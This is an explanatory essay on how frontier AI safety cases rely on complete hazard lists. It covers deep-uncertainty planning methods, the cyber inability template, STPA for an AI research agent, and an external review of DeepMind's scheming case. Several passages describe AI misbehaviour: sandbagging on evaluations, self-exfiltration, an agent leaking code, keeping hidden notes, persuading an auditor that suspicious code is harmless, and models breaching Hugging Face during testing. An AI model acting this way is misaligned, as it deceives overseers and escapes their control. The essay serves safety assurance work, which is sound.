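# Building AI safety cases when the threat list cannot be written down

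## Safety cases, hazard lists and deep uncertainty

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and autonomous vehicles, and a regulator or a company's board reads them before deciding whether the system may operate. Since about 2024, several developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have started writing safety cases or promised to.

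Most published designs for AI safety cases start from a list of hazards, or potential sources of harm. Hazards that come from an adversary are usually called threats. The author names the hazards, argues that each one is acceptable, and concludes that the whole system is. That conclusion holds only if the list leaves out nothing that matters, which is hard to show for a model that millions of people can use however they choose. Planners of reservoirs and flood defences have a related difficulty because they must build for decades ahead without an agreed forecast. They have developed ways to choose a plan without one, and some of these may let a safety case rely less on its hazard list.

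### Where the practice comes from

Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally meant following specific design rules. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, because a firm could obey the rules without assessing the safety of its whole system. Under a safety case, a system counts as unsafe until its developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. That argument has to be about outcomes, so a record of good practice is not enough.

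There is little evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that few empirical studies exist and that such studies are difficult to do, though most practitioners consider safety cases effective. Critics answer that an adequate case is very hard to write and review, so a weak one creates false assurance. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", meaning a document that approves a system without examining it.

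Feakins and colleagues think frontier AI is at risk of this. In their view, AI developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing bad, while aerospace engineers argue from the decisions they made throughout development to reduce the chance of harm. The absence of crashes among test aircraft is a small part of the engineers' argument.

### The parts of a safety case

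A claim is a statement that the author wants the reader to accept. An argument is the reasoning that leads from lower claims to a higher one, and evidence (test results, expert judgments, records) supports the claims at the bottom. A side-claim gives the reason a step in the reasoning is valid, for instance why five lower claims together are enough to support the one above them. A defeater is a stated reason a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. Authors often draw these parts as a tree, in a notation such as Goal Structuring Notation or Claims Arguments Evidence.

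Buhl and colleagues sketch a small example in which a developer wants to offer a model to anyone with a free online account. The first four rows of the table follow their sketch, and the last two add the side-claim that the argument needs and a defeater for it.

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. |
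| Scope | Open access through an online interface. The case lapses once the model improves beyond a set buffer, which includes a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software. |
| Argument | The model crosses none of a set of capability "red lines", so it could not cause such an event even if it tried. |
| Evidence | A risk identification report, the expert consultation that set the red lines, test results, a report from outside testers, and a forecast of later improvements. |
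| Side-claim | The red lines cover every capability that could lead to such an event. |
| Defeater | There is a route to 1,000 deaths for which nobody drew a red line. |

Some defeaters are straightforward to answer. Suppose a reviewer objects that the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability. The developer can train the model further on human demonstrations of the task and test it again. If the model still fails, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) counts that as strong evidence of inability, at least for the strategies that the demonstrations represent. The defeater in the table has no such answer. A developer could run ten times as many tests against the existing red lines and learn nothing about a missing one. This defeater attacks a completeness claim, the side-claim that a breakdown into parts leaves out nothing that matters.

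No real safety case removes all doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0, a method for building a safety case and rating the confidence it deserves, to an inability argument about cyber misuse. It recommends that whoever decides on deployment see both the level of confidence and the main sources of remaining doubt. A missing hazard is hard to report this way, because whoever writes the safety case can note that the hazard list may be incomplete but can't describe what is missing.

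### Four kinds of argument for frontier AI

Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds, and much later work uses their terms. The inability argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The control argument is that the measures around the model, such as monitoring, prevent it from causing one. The trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause great harm but reliably behaves as its developers intend. The deference argument is that the model is safe because AI advisors at least as credible as human experts judge it to be.

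Developers will probably rely on these arguments roughly in that order as models improve. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that inability and control arguments will eventually fail because both assume that capability stays below some threshold.

They also depend on a list of attacks. In each, a red team (people who play the attacker) writes down strategies for causing harm, and the developer shows that the strategies do not work. Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team is unlikely to think of every strategy, so they ask only that it be "sufficiently competitive" with real attackers. A trustworthiness argument doesn't need such a list, but it does need test situations that resemble deployment, and these can also be incomplete. Testers may never sample a rare input that still turns up among millions of users.

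### Who uses safety cases in late 2026

Google has made the most definite commitment to safety cases. Google DeepMind (2025), its AI laboratory, described a safety case as an assessable argument that severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a developer team must produce one when a model reaches a "critical capability level", the point at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. An internal governance body must then accept the remaining risk before external release and, for some of these capabilities, before high-risk internal use. Google derives the levels from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm in four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and AI research together with misalignment. A model that reaches none of the framework's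 capability levels counts as acceptable without a safety case, though Google says it keeps looking for further areas.

OpenAI has made less progress on safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, since each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

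When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it noted that the earlier version had required an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model crossed a certain threshold in AI research ability. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), instead commits the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and recommends that all frontier developers make "a strong argument" for safety at each capability threshold. The reports look much like safety cases. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its analysis of misalignment as eight numbered claims, the seventh of which is "Threat modeling is sufficient". This reads like a completeness claim, which is unusual to see stated so openly.

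Outside the companies, the main institution is the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In its 2024 plans, AISI judged that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the day. It chose to write detailed sketches with two frontier developers and research groups including Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Its researchers have since published several, including a template for cyber misuse.

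### Deep uncertainty and three kinds of ignorance

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the American research institute RAND gave the standard definition of deep uncertainty in their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, which model describes the system, what probabilities to put into it, or how to value the possible outcomes.

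Frontier AI meets every part of the definition. No accepted model links a capability score to deaths or damage. AISI observed that researchers disagree strongly about how likely severe risks are and how well particular safety methods work. There is also no agreed limit on acceptable harm. The example above uses a limit of one in ten million per year for an event with 1,000 deaths, while Clymer and colleagues give an illustrative limit of 0.1% over a deployment period for catastrophes that might involve thousands of deaths. If that period is a year, their limit is ten thousand times higher.

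Different kinds of unknowns call for different responses. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) separates known unknowns, which are identified hazards that are only partly understood, from unknown unknowns, which nobody has identified. For a safety case, it helps to divide the known unknowns further.

- **A known hazard of unknown probability.** Users will try to get past a model's safeguards to obtain help with a weapon. Everyone has this on the list. What nobody knows is how often they will succeed over a million sessions a day.
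- **A known kind of hazard with unknown details.** Outsiders will build better "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Developers expect this, but they can't test a model with scaffolding that does not exist yet.
- **A hazard nobody has thought of.** No current example is possible, since naming one would move it into another group.

The boundaries depend on the observer. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* gives the example of the 1987 stock market crash, which only a few people foresaw. The boundaries also change over time. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes cases that fall between the categories of current company policies, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself. Now that someone has described this case, it is a known kind of hazard with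 unknown details, and a developer can begin to prepare for it.

A developer who faces an unknown probability can try a range of values and see whether the conclusion changes. Unknown details are harder to handle, but the developer may still be able to represent their effect, for example as a sudden rise in the success rate of attacks. If nobody has thought of a hazard, the developer has nothing to vary and can at most argue that certain limits on harm would hold whatever the cause.

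### Three methods from water and climate planning

A reservoir or a storm barrier stands for decades, and its builders have to fix its size at the start. Climate models can disagree about whether a region will get wetter or drier, and forecasts of population and water demand are no more certain. Mengesha says that forecast-based planning usually goes wrong in one of two ways. Either the parties can't agree on assumptions and nothing happens, or they agree and the plan fails when the future turns out differently. A town may run short of water while its planners wait for agreement, or end up with an expensive structure of the wrong size because they built for the single best forecast. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that pursuing better predictions under this kind of uncertainty can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous, and that planners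 do better to look for actions that hold up across many futures.

Scenario discovery comes from RAND. An analyst simulates a plan over many possible futures, then searches the results for simple conditions that describe the futures in which the plan fails. David Groves and Lempert described the method in 2007, applying it to California's long-term water planning. It is now a regular step in robust decision making, RAND's broader method for testing plans under deep uncertainty.

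Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap analysis and set it out in a 2001 book. The analyst starts from the best available estimates and asks how wrong they could be before the plan exceeds a loss limit, the largest harm the decision-maker has agreed in advance to accept. The method requires no probabilities, which is a large part of why it appeals to planners who cannot agree on them.

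Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues in the Netherlands introduced dynamic adaptive pathways in 2013, with the Rhine delta as their case. The planner chooses a first action, prepares later alternatives, and agrees beforehand which signals will trigger a switch. A region can then start with modest flood defences without depending entirely on a modest rise in sea level.

### Use in AI so far

No published frontier safety case appears to use any of the three. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions robust decision making as a candidate for decisions about frontier AI, but says the suitability of such techniques "remains largely untested". *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series of articles on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends simulation methods from this family to AI governance researchers.

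Mengesha comes closest. The paper criticises company safety policies for lacking outside signposts and agreed adaptation pathways. It proposes a public registry where developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file "if-then" plans for specified scenarios, including the thresholds that would trigger action and the resources set aside for it. The registry would help coordinate a response after prevention has failed, but it doesn't show that a particular system is safe to deploy. Using the methods to show that is still only a proposal, with no worked example.

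These methods will probably be somewhat difficult to transfer to AI. Hydrologists have physical models and long records of rainfall and river flow to check them against, but no comparable model exists for the misuse of an AI system. Attackers, unlike rivers, also look for ways around the safeguards they meet. And a simulation varies only the factors its builder included, so it can omit the same unforeseen hazards as the list.

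## Finding where a safety case relies on a complete list

Completeness claims are easy to miss because authors often leave them unstated, or note them at the edge of a diagram without evidence. A reviewer can find them by checking what kind of step each part of the argument takes. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks that relies mainly on two kinds of step, decomposition and substitution. Decomposition splits a claim into parts and works only if the parts cover the whole, so every decomposition carries a completeness claim, whether stated or not. Substitution replaces a claim that nobody can test directly with a similar one that can be tested, and it works only if the replacement is representative. The reviewer's job is to mark each decomposition, write out the completeness claim if it is missing, and note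 whether evidence, a definition or nothing supports it.

### From the top claim to a test score

Goemans and colleagues number their claims by level and mark side-claims with an x. The top claim is that the system's overall risk is acceptable, and below it is one claim for each domain of risk. They develop only C1.1, the claim that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. C1.1 splits into C2.1, that the model gives no "uplift" to attackers who use conventional methods, and C2.2, that it poses no risk of novel attacks. Uplift here means only that the model raises an attacker to a higher tier out of seven, which run from a novice with no technical skill to a well-resourced state.

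C2.1 then splits into risk models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. The example, C3.1, concerns a technical non-expert, perhaps a data analyst with $1,000 and a few weeks, who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Nobody can test this on a real power grid, so the argument relies on two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a test system to retrieve a hidden string. The threshold is the score of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. If the model scores no higher, and the evaluators tried hard enough to bring out its ability, the result supports C3.1 and, in turn, C2.1.

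Six of the side-claims along this route are completeness claims.

| Claim | What it takes to be complete | Support in the template |
|---|---|---|
| C1.X | The major domains of risk (it adds that their sum is acceptable) | Third-party assessments, standard hazard analyses |
| C2.x | The types of cyberattack: conventional and novel | A definition |
| C3.x | The choice of risk models | Outside risk modelling, external validation |
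| C5.x | The aspects of the proxy tasks that matter: choice of task and pass mark | None; an assumption |
| C6.x | The ways of running the evaluation | Expert input |
| C8.x | The reasons a test might understate the model's ability | None; an assumption |

C1.X claims both that the developer has identified every domain and that the domains' total risk is acceptable, and each claim needs separate evidence. A developer might identify every domain and still exceed the limit, since four domains that each carry half the acceptable risk together carry twice the limit. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative limit because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical one reliably. That choice is honest, but it leaves a reviewer with no figures to add up.

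C3.x has better support, though Goemans and colleagues point out that governments keep some methods of attack secret. They suggest that developers work with national cybersecurity authorities, which helps only with attacks that somebody already knows about.

Both assumptions, C5.x and C8.x, look doubtful on the template's own terms. Goemans and colleagues warn that a model's abilities may interact, so that combined test scores fail to capture what it can do in practice. How to combine the scores therefore looks like a third aspect of the proxy tasks, which C5.x omits. Under C8.x, a score can be misleadingly low either because the evaluators made too little effort or because the model deliberately underperformed ("sandbagging"). But too little effort means less than an attacker could reasonably be expected to make, so an unforeseeable technique invented three months after release fits neither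 description. A reviewer can often make progress on a completeness claim that has no evidence behind it by looking for one counterexample.

### A list that is complete by definition

C2.x is the claim that conventional and novel attacks together cover every cyberattack that might matter. Goemans and colleagues treat the two as opposites, so they count the claim as logically true and offer no evidence for it. But their glossary defines a conventional attack as one that uses well-understood, currently observed techniques, and a novel attack as one that uses speculative AI capabilities for currently unknown methods. An attack that researchers have described in print but nobody has carried out fits neither definition. Defining a novel attack as any attack that isn't conventional would close this gap.

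After the repair, C2.x cannot be false, but it is also uninformative, because a developer can complete any list by adding "everything else" as the last entry, however few risk models it has identified. The whole difficulty is now in supporting C2.2, the claim about that last entry.

C2.2 is worded as an absolute claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks. Goemans and colleagues accept that a developer may be unable to foresee such attacks or test for them, so they rely on what the developer does after release. It monitors the use of the system and the wider threat landscape, with help from specialist firms, government agencies and groups that share intelligence. A revision protocol commits the developer to reopening the safety case when monitoring reveals a new risk, and an emergency protocol describes how it would take the system offline if the case were failing.

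At most, this evidence shows that the developer would notice a novel attack and react. That supports a weaker claim about how much harm an attack does before the developer reacts, but it doesn't show that novel attacks will not happen. Feakins and colleagues object that C2.2 rests on evidence with no argument in between. This is slightly harsh as a complaint about notation, because Claims Arguments Evidence lets evidence support a claim directly at the bottom of the tree. But they have a point about the substance, because no argument could get from a monitoring plan to "no risk".

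*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* sketches a more modest argument, with invented figures. In it, monitoring detects any novel attack within one day, the developer revises the safety case within five more, and the system goes offline within another, for a total of seven days. The argument also relies on a separate claim that no novel attack will do more than $1 billion of harm in seven days, because no past attack did so in the week after its detection. A reviewer can at least check a time limit and a loss limit. But the historical comparison is weak because it counts only harm after detection, while an intruder may do damage for months before anyone notices, and because past attackers had no frontier model to help them.

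Goemans and colleagues attach two defeaters to C2.2 and leave both for whoever writes a real safety case to answer. Harm may occur before monitoring can detect it and the developer can respond (D2.1). If the model is open-weight, users can copy it and run it themselves, and the developer cannot take those copies offline. Developers also have strong incentives not to shut a model down or withdraw it from the market (D2.2).

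*Assessing confidence* estimates how likely each defeater is to hold, using a panel of 50 simulated experts, all instances of the small model GPT-4o-mini. The panel gave 71% for D2.1 and 67% for D2.2, and the answers varied by about six percentage points over ten runs. This suggests that the estimates are repeatable but doesn't show that they are accurate. A reviewer would learn more from a record of shutdown drills and the name of the person who can order a shutdown.

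The reasoning here is also circular, as *Assessing confidence* acknowledges. The developer monitors because it can't list the novel hazards. But if doubts remain about the monitoring, someone must assess the risk of accepting them, which requires some idea of the hazards that monitoring might miss. To avoid this, the paper suggests arguing that society or the affected systems could absorb the harm, but it gives the idea only one sentence.

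### Testing only the easiest attacks

Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers can test at least the "easiest" risk models, which require the least sophisticated capabilities, instead of testing every one. If the AI model can't help with those, it probably can't help with anything harder. The safety case would then depend much less on C3.x, because a missing risk model wouldn't weaken it as long as that risk model was harder than one already on the list.

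The shortcut assumes that all attacks can be ranked in a single order of difficulty, but some pairs have no clear order. A given attack takes less skill against a small firm than against a well-defended power grid. But it is unclear whether running a convincing phishing campaign is easier than finding a flaw in old software, because that depends on the attacker. When neither attack is clearly easier, the developer has to test both. To be sure of finding every attack that has no easier one below it, the developer would still need a complete list of attacks, so the shortcut only reduces the amount of testing.

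It also assumes that what is hard for people is hard for models. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 was already good at finding vulnerabilities but almost never succeeded in developing exploits on its own. A developer who tested only exploitation would have badly underrated the model.

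The template also does not account for scale. If an apprentice uses a model to run a thousand attacks in the time that one used to take, the template records no uplift, because the attacker is still an apprentice. In their conclusion, Goemans and colleagues mention scale and AI systems that act without a human attacker as topics for future research.

A reviewer can use data the developer should already have to check the assumption that a model that fails easier tasks will also fail harder ones. The reviewer can rank the test tasks from easiest to hardest by human standards, then count how often the model solved a hard task despite failing an easier one. A few reversals may be noise, but if there are many, failure on the easy tasks is weak evidence that the model would fail the hard ones.

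### Cyber inability claims since 2024

When Goemans and colleagues wrote, no language model release had led to novel cyberattacks, and they called the prospect speculative, which was fair at the time. The situation for leading models has since changed completely.

OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Also in November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described the first reported spying campaign orchestrated by AI. By February 2026, OpenAI was treating a new model as "High" in cyber capability. It had no definitive proof that the model reached that level, but it could no longer rule it out, which an inability argument requires the developer to do.

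OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which announced this, is good practice for a reviewer because it contains an unlabelled completeness claim. OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm by the routes it was worried about. Each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and operating consistently. OpenAI matched a benchmark to each skill. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one benchmark, and OpenAI judged them to be below High after weighing these results with other evidence. This reasoning is sound only if future severe attacks will need the same three skills as past ones.

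In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training had asked Claude Mythos Preview to find serious vulnerabilities overnight and had a working exploit by morning. This is very close to what C3.1 rules out, although the target was not national infrastructure. The model had also mostly saturated Anthropic's existing benchmarks, so a pass mark on those tasks would have been little use. Goemans and colleagues had suggested that steady trends within a family of models might offer some evidence against abrupt jumps in capability, but the jump to Mythos Preview came within about a month of Anthropic describing Opus 4.6 as much weaker at exploitation.

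SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reported in May that Google's threat analysts had found the first confirmed case of a criminal group using AI to build a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The group's mistakes probably spoiled the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI models undergoing an evaluation with reduced safeguards broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. They took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, well within the seven days of the illustrative argument above. The breach also falls outside the template, which deals with human attackers and deployment, because it had no human attacker and happened during testing.

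Cheaper models have followed the leading ones to High, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High, including the least expensive. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a level above High, "Critical", as the ability either to devise and carry out novel strategies against well-defended targets, given only a general goal, or to find and exploit unknown flaws in many such systems without human help. In September the company released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at that level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as able to develop new ways of exploiting unknown flaws, and the case for releasing it rests on safeguards, monitoring and alignment.

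So a developer can no longer make the cyber inability argument for a leading model, though it may still work for a much weaker one. A developer who argues from safeguards instead still has to claim that a list is complete, in this case a list of attacks.

### What one doubtful completeness claim costs

*Assessing confidence* calculates how doubts combine in the seven-day claim. Each of the claim's three parts (detection, revision and shutdown) needs evidence and a side-claim that the evidence is relevant, and one more side-claim joins the three parts together. All seven items must be true. If they are independent, confidence in the whole claim is the product of the confidence in each item. For the whole to reach 95%, each item needs about 99.3%. With 95% for each item, the whole would reach only about 70%.

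Suppose a reviewer adds an eighth item, that no route to unacceptable harm lies outside the seven-day argument, and is 80% confident in it. The total falls to 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%. More work on the original seven items barely helps. Raising each of them to 99.9% brings the total to about 79%, and certainty about all seven would bring it only to 80%. Raising the completeness claim to 90% and leaving everything else alone gives 85.5%.

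The items may not be independent, since several may depend on the same staff and budget, but this makes little difference here. If the two doubts never occur together, they add up to 25% and the total is 75%, while if the smaller doubt lies entirely within the larger, the total is 80%. Any other overlap gives a total between those figures.

The 80% is only an illustration, and there is reason to be wary of such numbers. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, say the absolute values mean little and should be used only for comparison. In one set of interviews with 19 safety practitioners, 13 viewed quantitative confidence methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Even comparisons can mislead, because an author who writes down the completeness claim reports 76%, while another with the same evidence who leaves it out reports 95%. Before comparing two safety cases,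 a reviewer should add any missing completeness claims to both.

### A checklist for unknowns, and what counts as a hazard

*Assessing confidence* provides a checklist of defeaters for finding such gaps. One part is for checking whether the safety case's author has allowed for attackers with undisclosed tools, unexpected uses and users, and rare events of high impact, and has admitted that some risks can't be predicted. Another part, headed "completeness uncertainty", covers interactions with surrounding infrastructure, side effects of changes to the system, and assumptions in one safety case that conflict with those in another. The checklist also includes a prompt to name at least one threat that nobody in the literature is discussing, which is meant to counter the tendency to list whatever comes to mind first.

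These prompts should make a list longer and better, but they can't show that it is complete. For unknown unknowns, the checklist's example of a good response is to state the limits of the evidence and set up a monitoring plan, which raises the difficulties of C2.2 again. Assurance 2.0 is stricter than the checklist. It treats a claim attacked by a defeater as unsupported, along with every claim above it, until someone refutes the defeater or formally accepts it as a remaining doubt. An open defeater against C1.X would therefore leave the whole safety case unsupported.

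A list also needs a clear rule for what belongs on it. Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for frontier AI lack one. Some researchers count only catastrophes, with billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, while others count a capability such as helping to create weapons. In their example, a model trained towards a slightly wrong goal might count as a hazard from the start, only once the damage passes some threshold, or only if the model is superintelligent and scheming, and they ask who decides. They propose using the standard vocabulary of safety engineering, which distinguishes a hazard from a hazardous event, meaning an event that can cause harm.

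The objection matters because nobody can check whether a list is complete when its entries are of different kinds. The template's top level lists cyber risk, which is a means of attack, weapons risk, which is a class of weapon, and loss of control, which is a failure of the developer's authority over the model. The Hugging Face breach was arguably both a cyberattack and a loss of control. If separate teams handled the two domains, each could reasonably leave a case like that to the other.

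Consistent definitions would close gaps like this, but they wouldn't make a list complete. The top claim in Feakins and colleagues' own example argument is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They support it by examining two hazardous events, deceptive alignment and capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A reviewer who marked up that argument would have to add the same side-claim, that nothing else could lead to a catastrophe.

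## Estimating what a hazard list has missed

A developer can search for missing hazards more systematically than by asking experts what worries them, and a reviewer can use the results to estimate how much the search has missed.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature and says most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Red-teaming helps, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that it can miss important classes of risk. A red team's findings depend on its members, their instructions, how many rounds of attack they try and which tools the model can use, so finding nothing does not show that the risk is low.

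### Working from a diagram of the system

Engineers in aviation, rail and car-making use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to analyse hazards. It treats harm as a failure of control, in which a person, team or program that should have constrained a process did not. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied it to an AI agent that runs research experiments inside an AI company and might leak the company's code. The scenario came from an earlier sketch of a control safety case.

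The analysis has four stages:

1. The analyst lists the losses that stakeholders will not accept and the hazards that lead to them. (In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will cause a loss under the worst surrounding conditions, which is narrower than the usual meaning.) Mylius listed six losses, took 18 hazards from an assumed threat model, and followed one of each: the company loses intellectual property because the agent sends sensitive data outside.
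2. The analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what feedback returns. Here it included the agent, the software that routes its work, the models that monitor it, a human auditor, and the "blue team" of developers who can shut the deployment down.
3. For every command in the diagram, the analyst asks four questions about how it could become unsafe.
4. For every unsafe command, the analyst asks why it might happen.

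The table shows the third stage for one command, the blue team's order to shut the agent down.

| Question | Unsafe version |
|---|---|
| What if nobody gives the command? | The agent keeps running while it leaks code. |
| What if someone gives it wrongly? | The team shuts the agent down when nothing has leaked. |
| What if it comes at the wrong time? | The team delays the shutdown after an attempted leak. |
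| What if it lasts for the wrong time? | The agent stays off long after the team has fixed the problem. |

In the fourth stage, Mylius asked why the team might delay. Research leaders may want an urgent experiment finished, the security staff may lack the authority to overrule them, and the team may convince itself that closer monitoring is enough. For other commands, the possible causes included a bug that leaves the agent's memory intact after a reset, with no check that the reset worked. The agent could also keep notes for itself in ordinary files, or persuade the auditor that suspicious code was harmless.

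Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Mylius compares the STPA results with the earlier sketch, which was never meant to be exhaustive, and nobody gave the same system to one team using STPA and another using brainstorming. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. A pilot of STPA at Google provides some practical evidence. Two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of Google's services and found defects. Finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, but that judgement was made in hindsight, and the pilot was not about AI risk.

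The clearer benefit is that a reviewer can check the work. A diagram with 24 commands produces 96 questions, and the reviewer can see which ones have no answer. But the analysis can only be complete if the list of losses and the diagram are complete. All six of Mylius's losses fall on the AI company, though he notes that a full analysis might add others, such as harm to national security. If the diagram omits a contractor who can also change the agent's permissions, the analyst won't ask what happens when the contractor makes a mistake.

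### An outside review of DeepMind's scheming case

Another way to lengthen a list is to have outsiders write their own. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes what six reviewers found when each spent about one day a week on the safety case for three months. They first read it separately, to avoid influencing one another, and set out to show that the system was unsafe. They used Assurance 2.0, which one of the six, Robin Bloomfield, co-developed.

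DeepMind argues that a misaligned model would need two capabilities to cause severe harm, and that tests show the model being assessed lacks at least one of them. The capabilities are stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances and how to use it. The claim that both are needed is a completeness claim, because it allows two sets of tests to stand in for every route to severe harm. If some route needs neither capability, a model could fail every test and still be dangerous.

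DeepMind supports its claim that an AI would need stealth by comparing AI with employees. It argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. In the safety case, DeepMind describes its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph making the comparison.

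They offer two counter-examples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate put the cost to the British economy alone at up to £2.3 billion. On 1 August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, causing losses of more than $460 million. In both cases, a single change passed the ordinary checks without any need for stealth and reached a system where it could do great damage.

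DeepMind had given no threshold for severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own: more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than $500 million, so CrowdStrike is the better example. But one good counter-example is enough to refute a claim that people under ordinary oversight *cannot* cause severe harm.

DeepMind could answer that both events were accidents and that its safety case is about scheming. But the top claim in its diagram is the broader one that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned". The reviewers took this wording to be deliberate, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The CrowdStrike outage is direct evidence against that assumption. DeepMind could narrow the claim to scheming, but it would then need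 another safety case for accidents.

The reviewers also drew up their own routes to severe harm. Three of them begin with an employee's mistake:

- A researcher tests an agent in a "sandbox", an environment meant to be isolated, but leaves it connected to real systems.
- A coding agent makes a risky configuration change, and the person reviewing it doesn't notice.
- A security tool writes a patch that fixes one weakness and introduces another.

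The model needs neither stealth nor situational awareness in these cases, though both would help it. In a fourth route, which does not require misalignment, staff gradually hand over so much work that nobody understands the system well enough to notice when it goes wrong. The reviewers rated the three employee mistakes as moderately plausible without extra defences, based on their judgement rather than measured frequencies.

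DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the published review includes no reply from the company. It is unclear whether DeepMind used the safety case to decide on deployment or published it as research, so the reviewers may have held it to a standard it was not written to meet. The reviewers call the safety case unusually explicit compared with what other developers publish, and say its gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

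### What developers commit to look for

Few developers commit to searching for risks outside their existing categories. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0%, meaning the framework does not mention it, to 100%. One researcher gave the first score in most areas, and two others then checked all the scores.

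Nine of the 12 companies scored 0% on finding previously unknown risks, and the other three scored at most 10%, the level for a bare mention. Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA say that testing might reveal new or emerging risks, but they don't describe how they would look for them. These scores are low even for this study, in which the median company scored 18% overall. OpenAI promised more in an early version of its framework, which set up a dedicated workstream for new categories of risk and described its existing categories as "almost certainly not exhaustive".

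The scores measure what companies promise in one document, so a company that searches hard without promising to still scores zero. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, is more generous in its comparison. It notes Google's promise to keep looking for further areas of risk, red-teaming and bug bounties at Anthropic and OpenAI that may uncover unknown threats, and Meta's workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes. Stelling and colleagues credit Meta's workshops under a separate criterion for monitoring after release, where Meta scores 50%.

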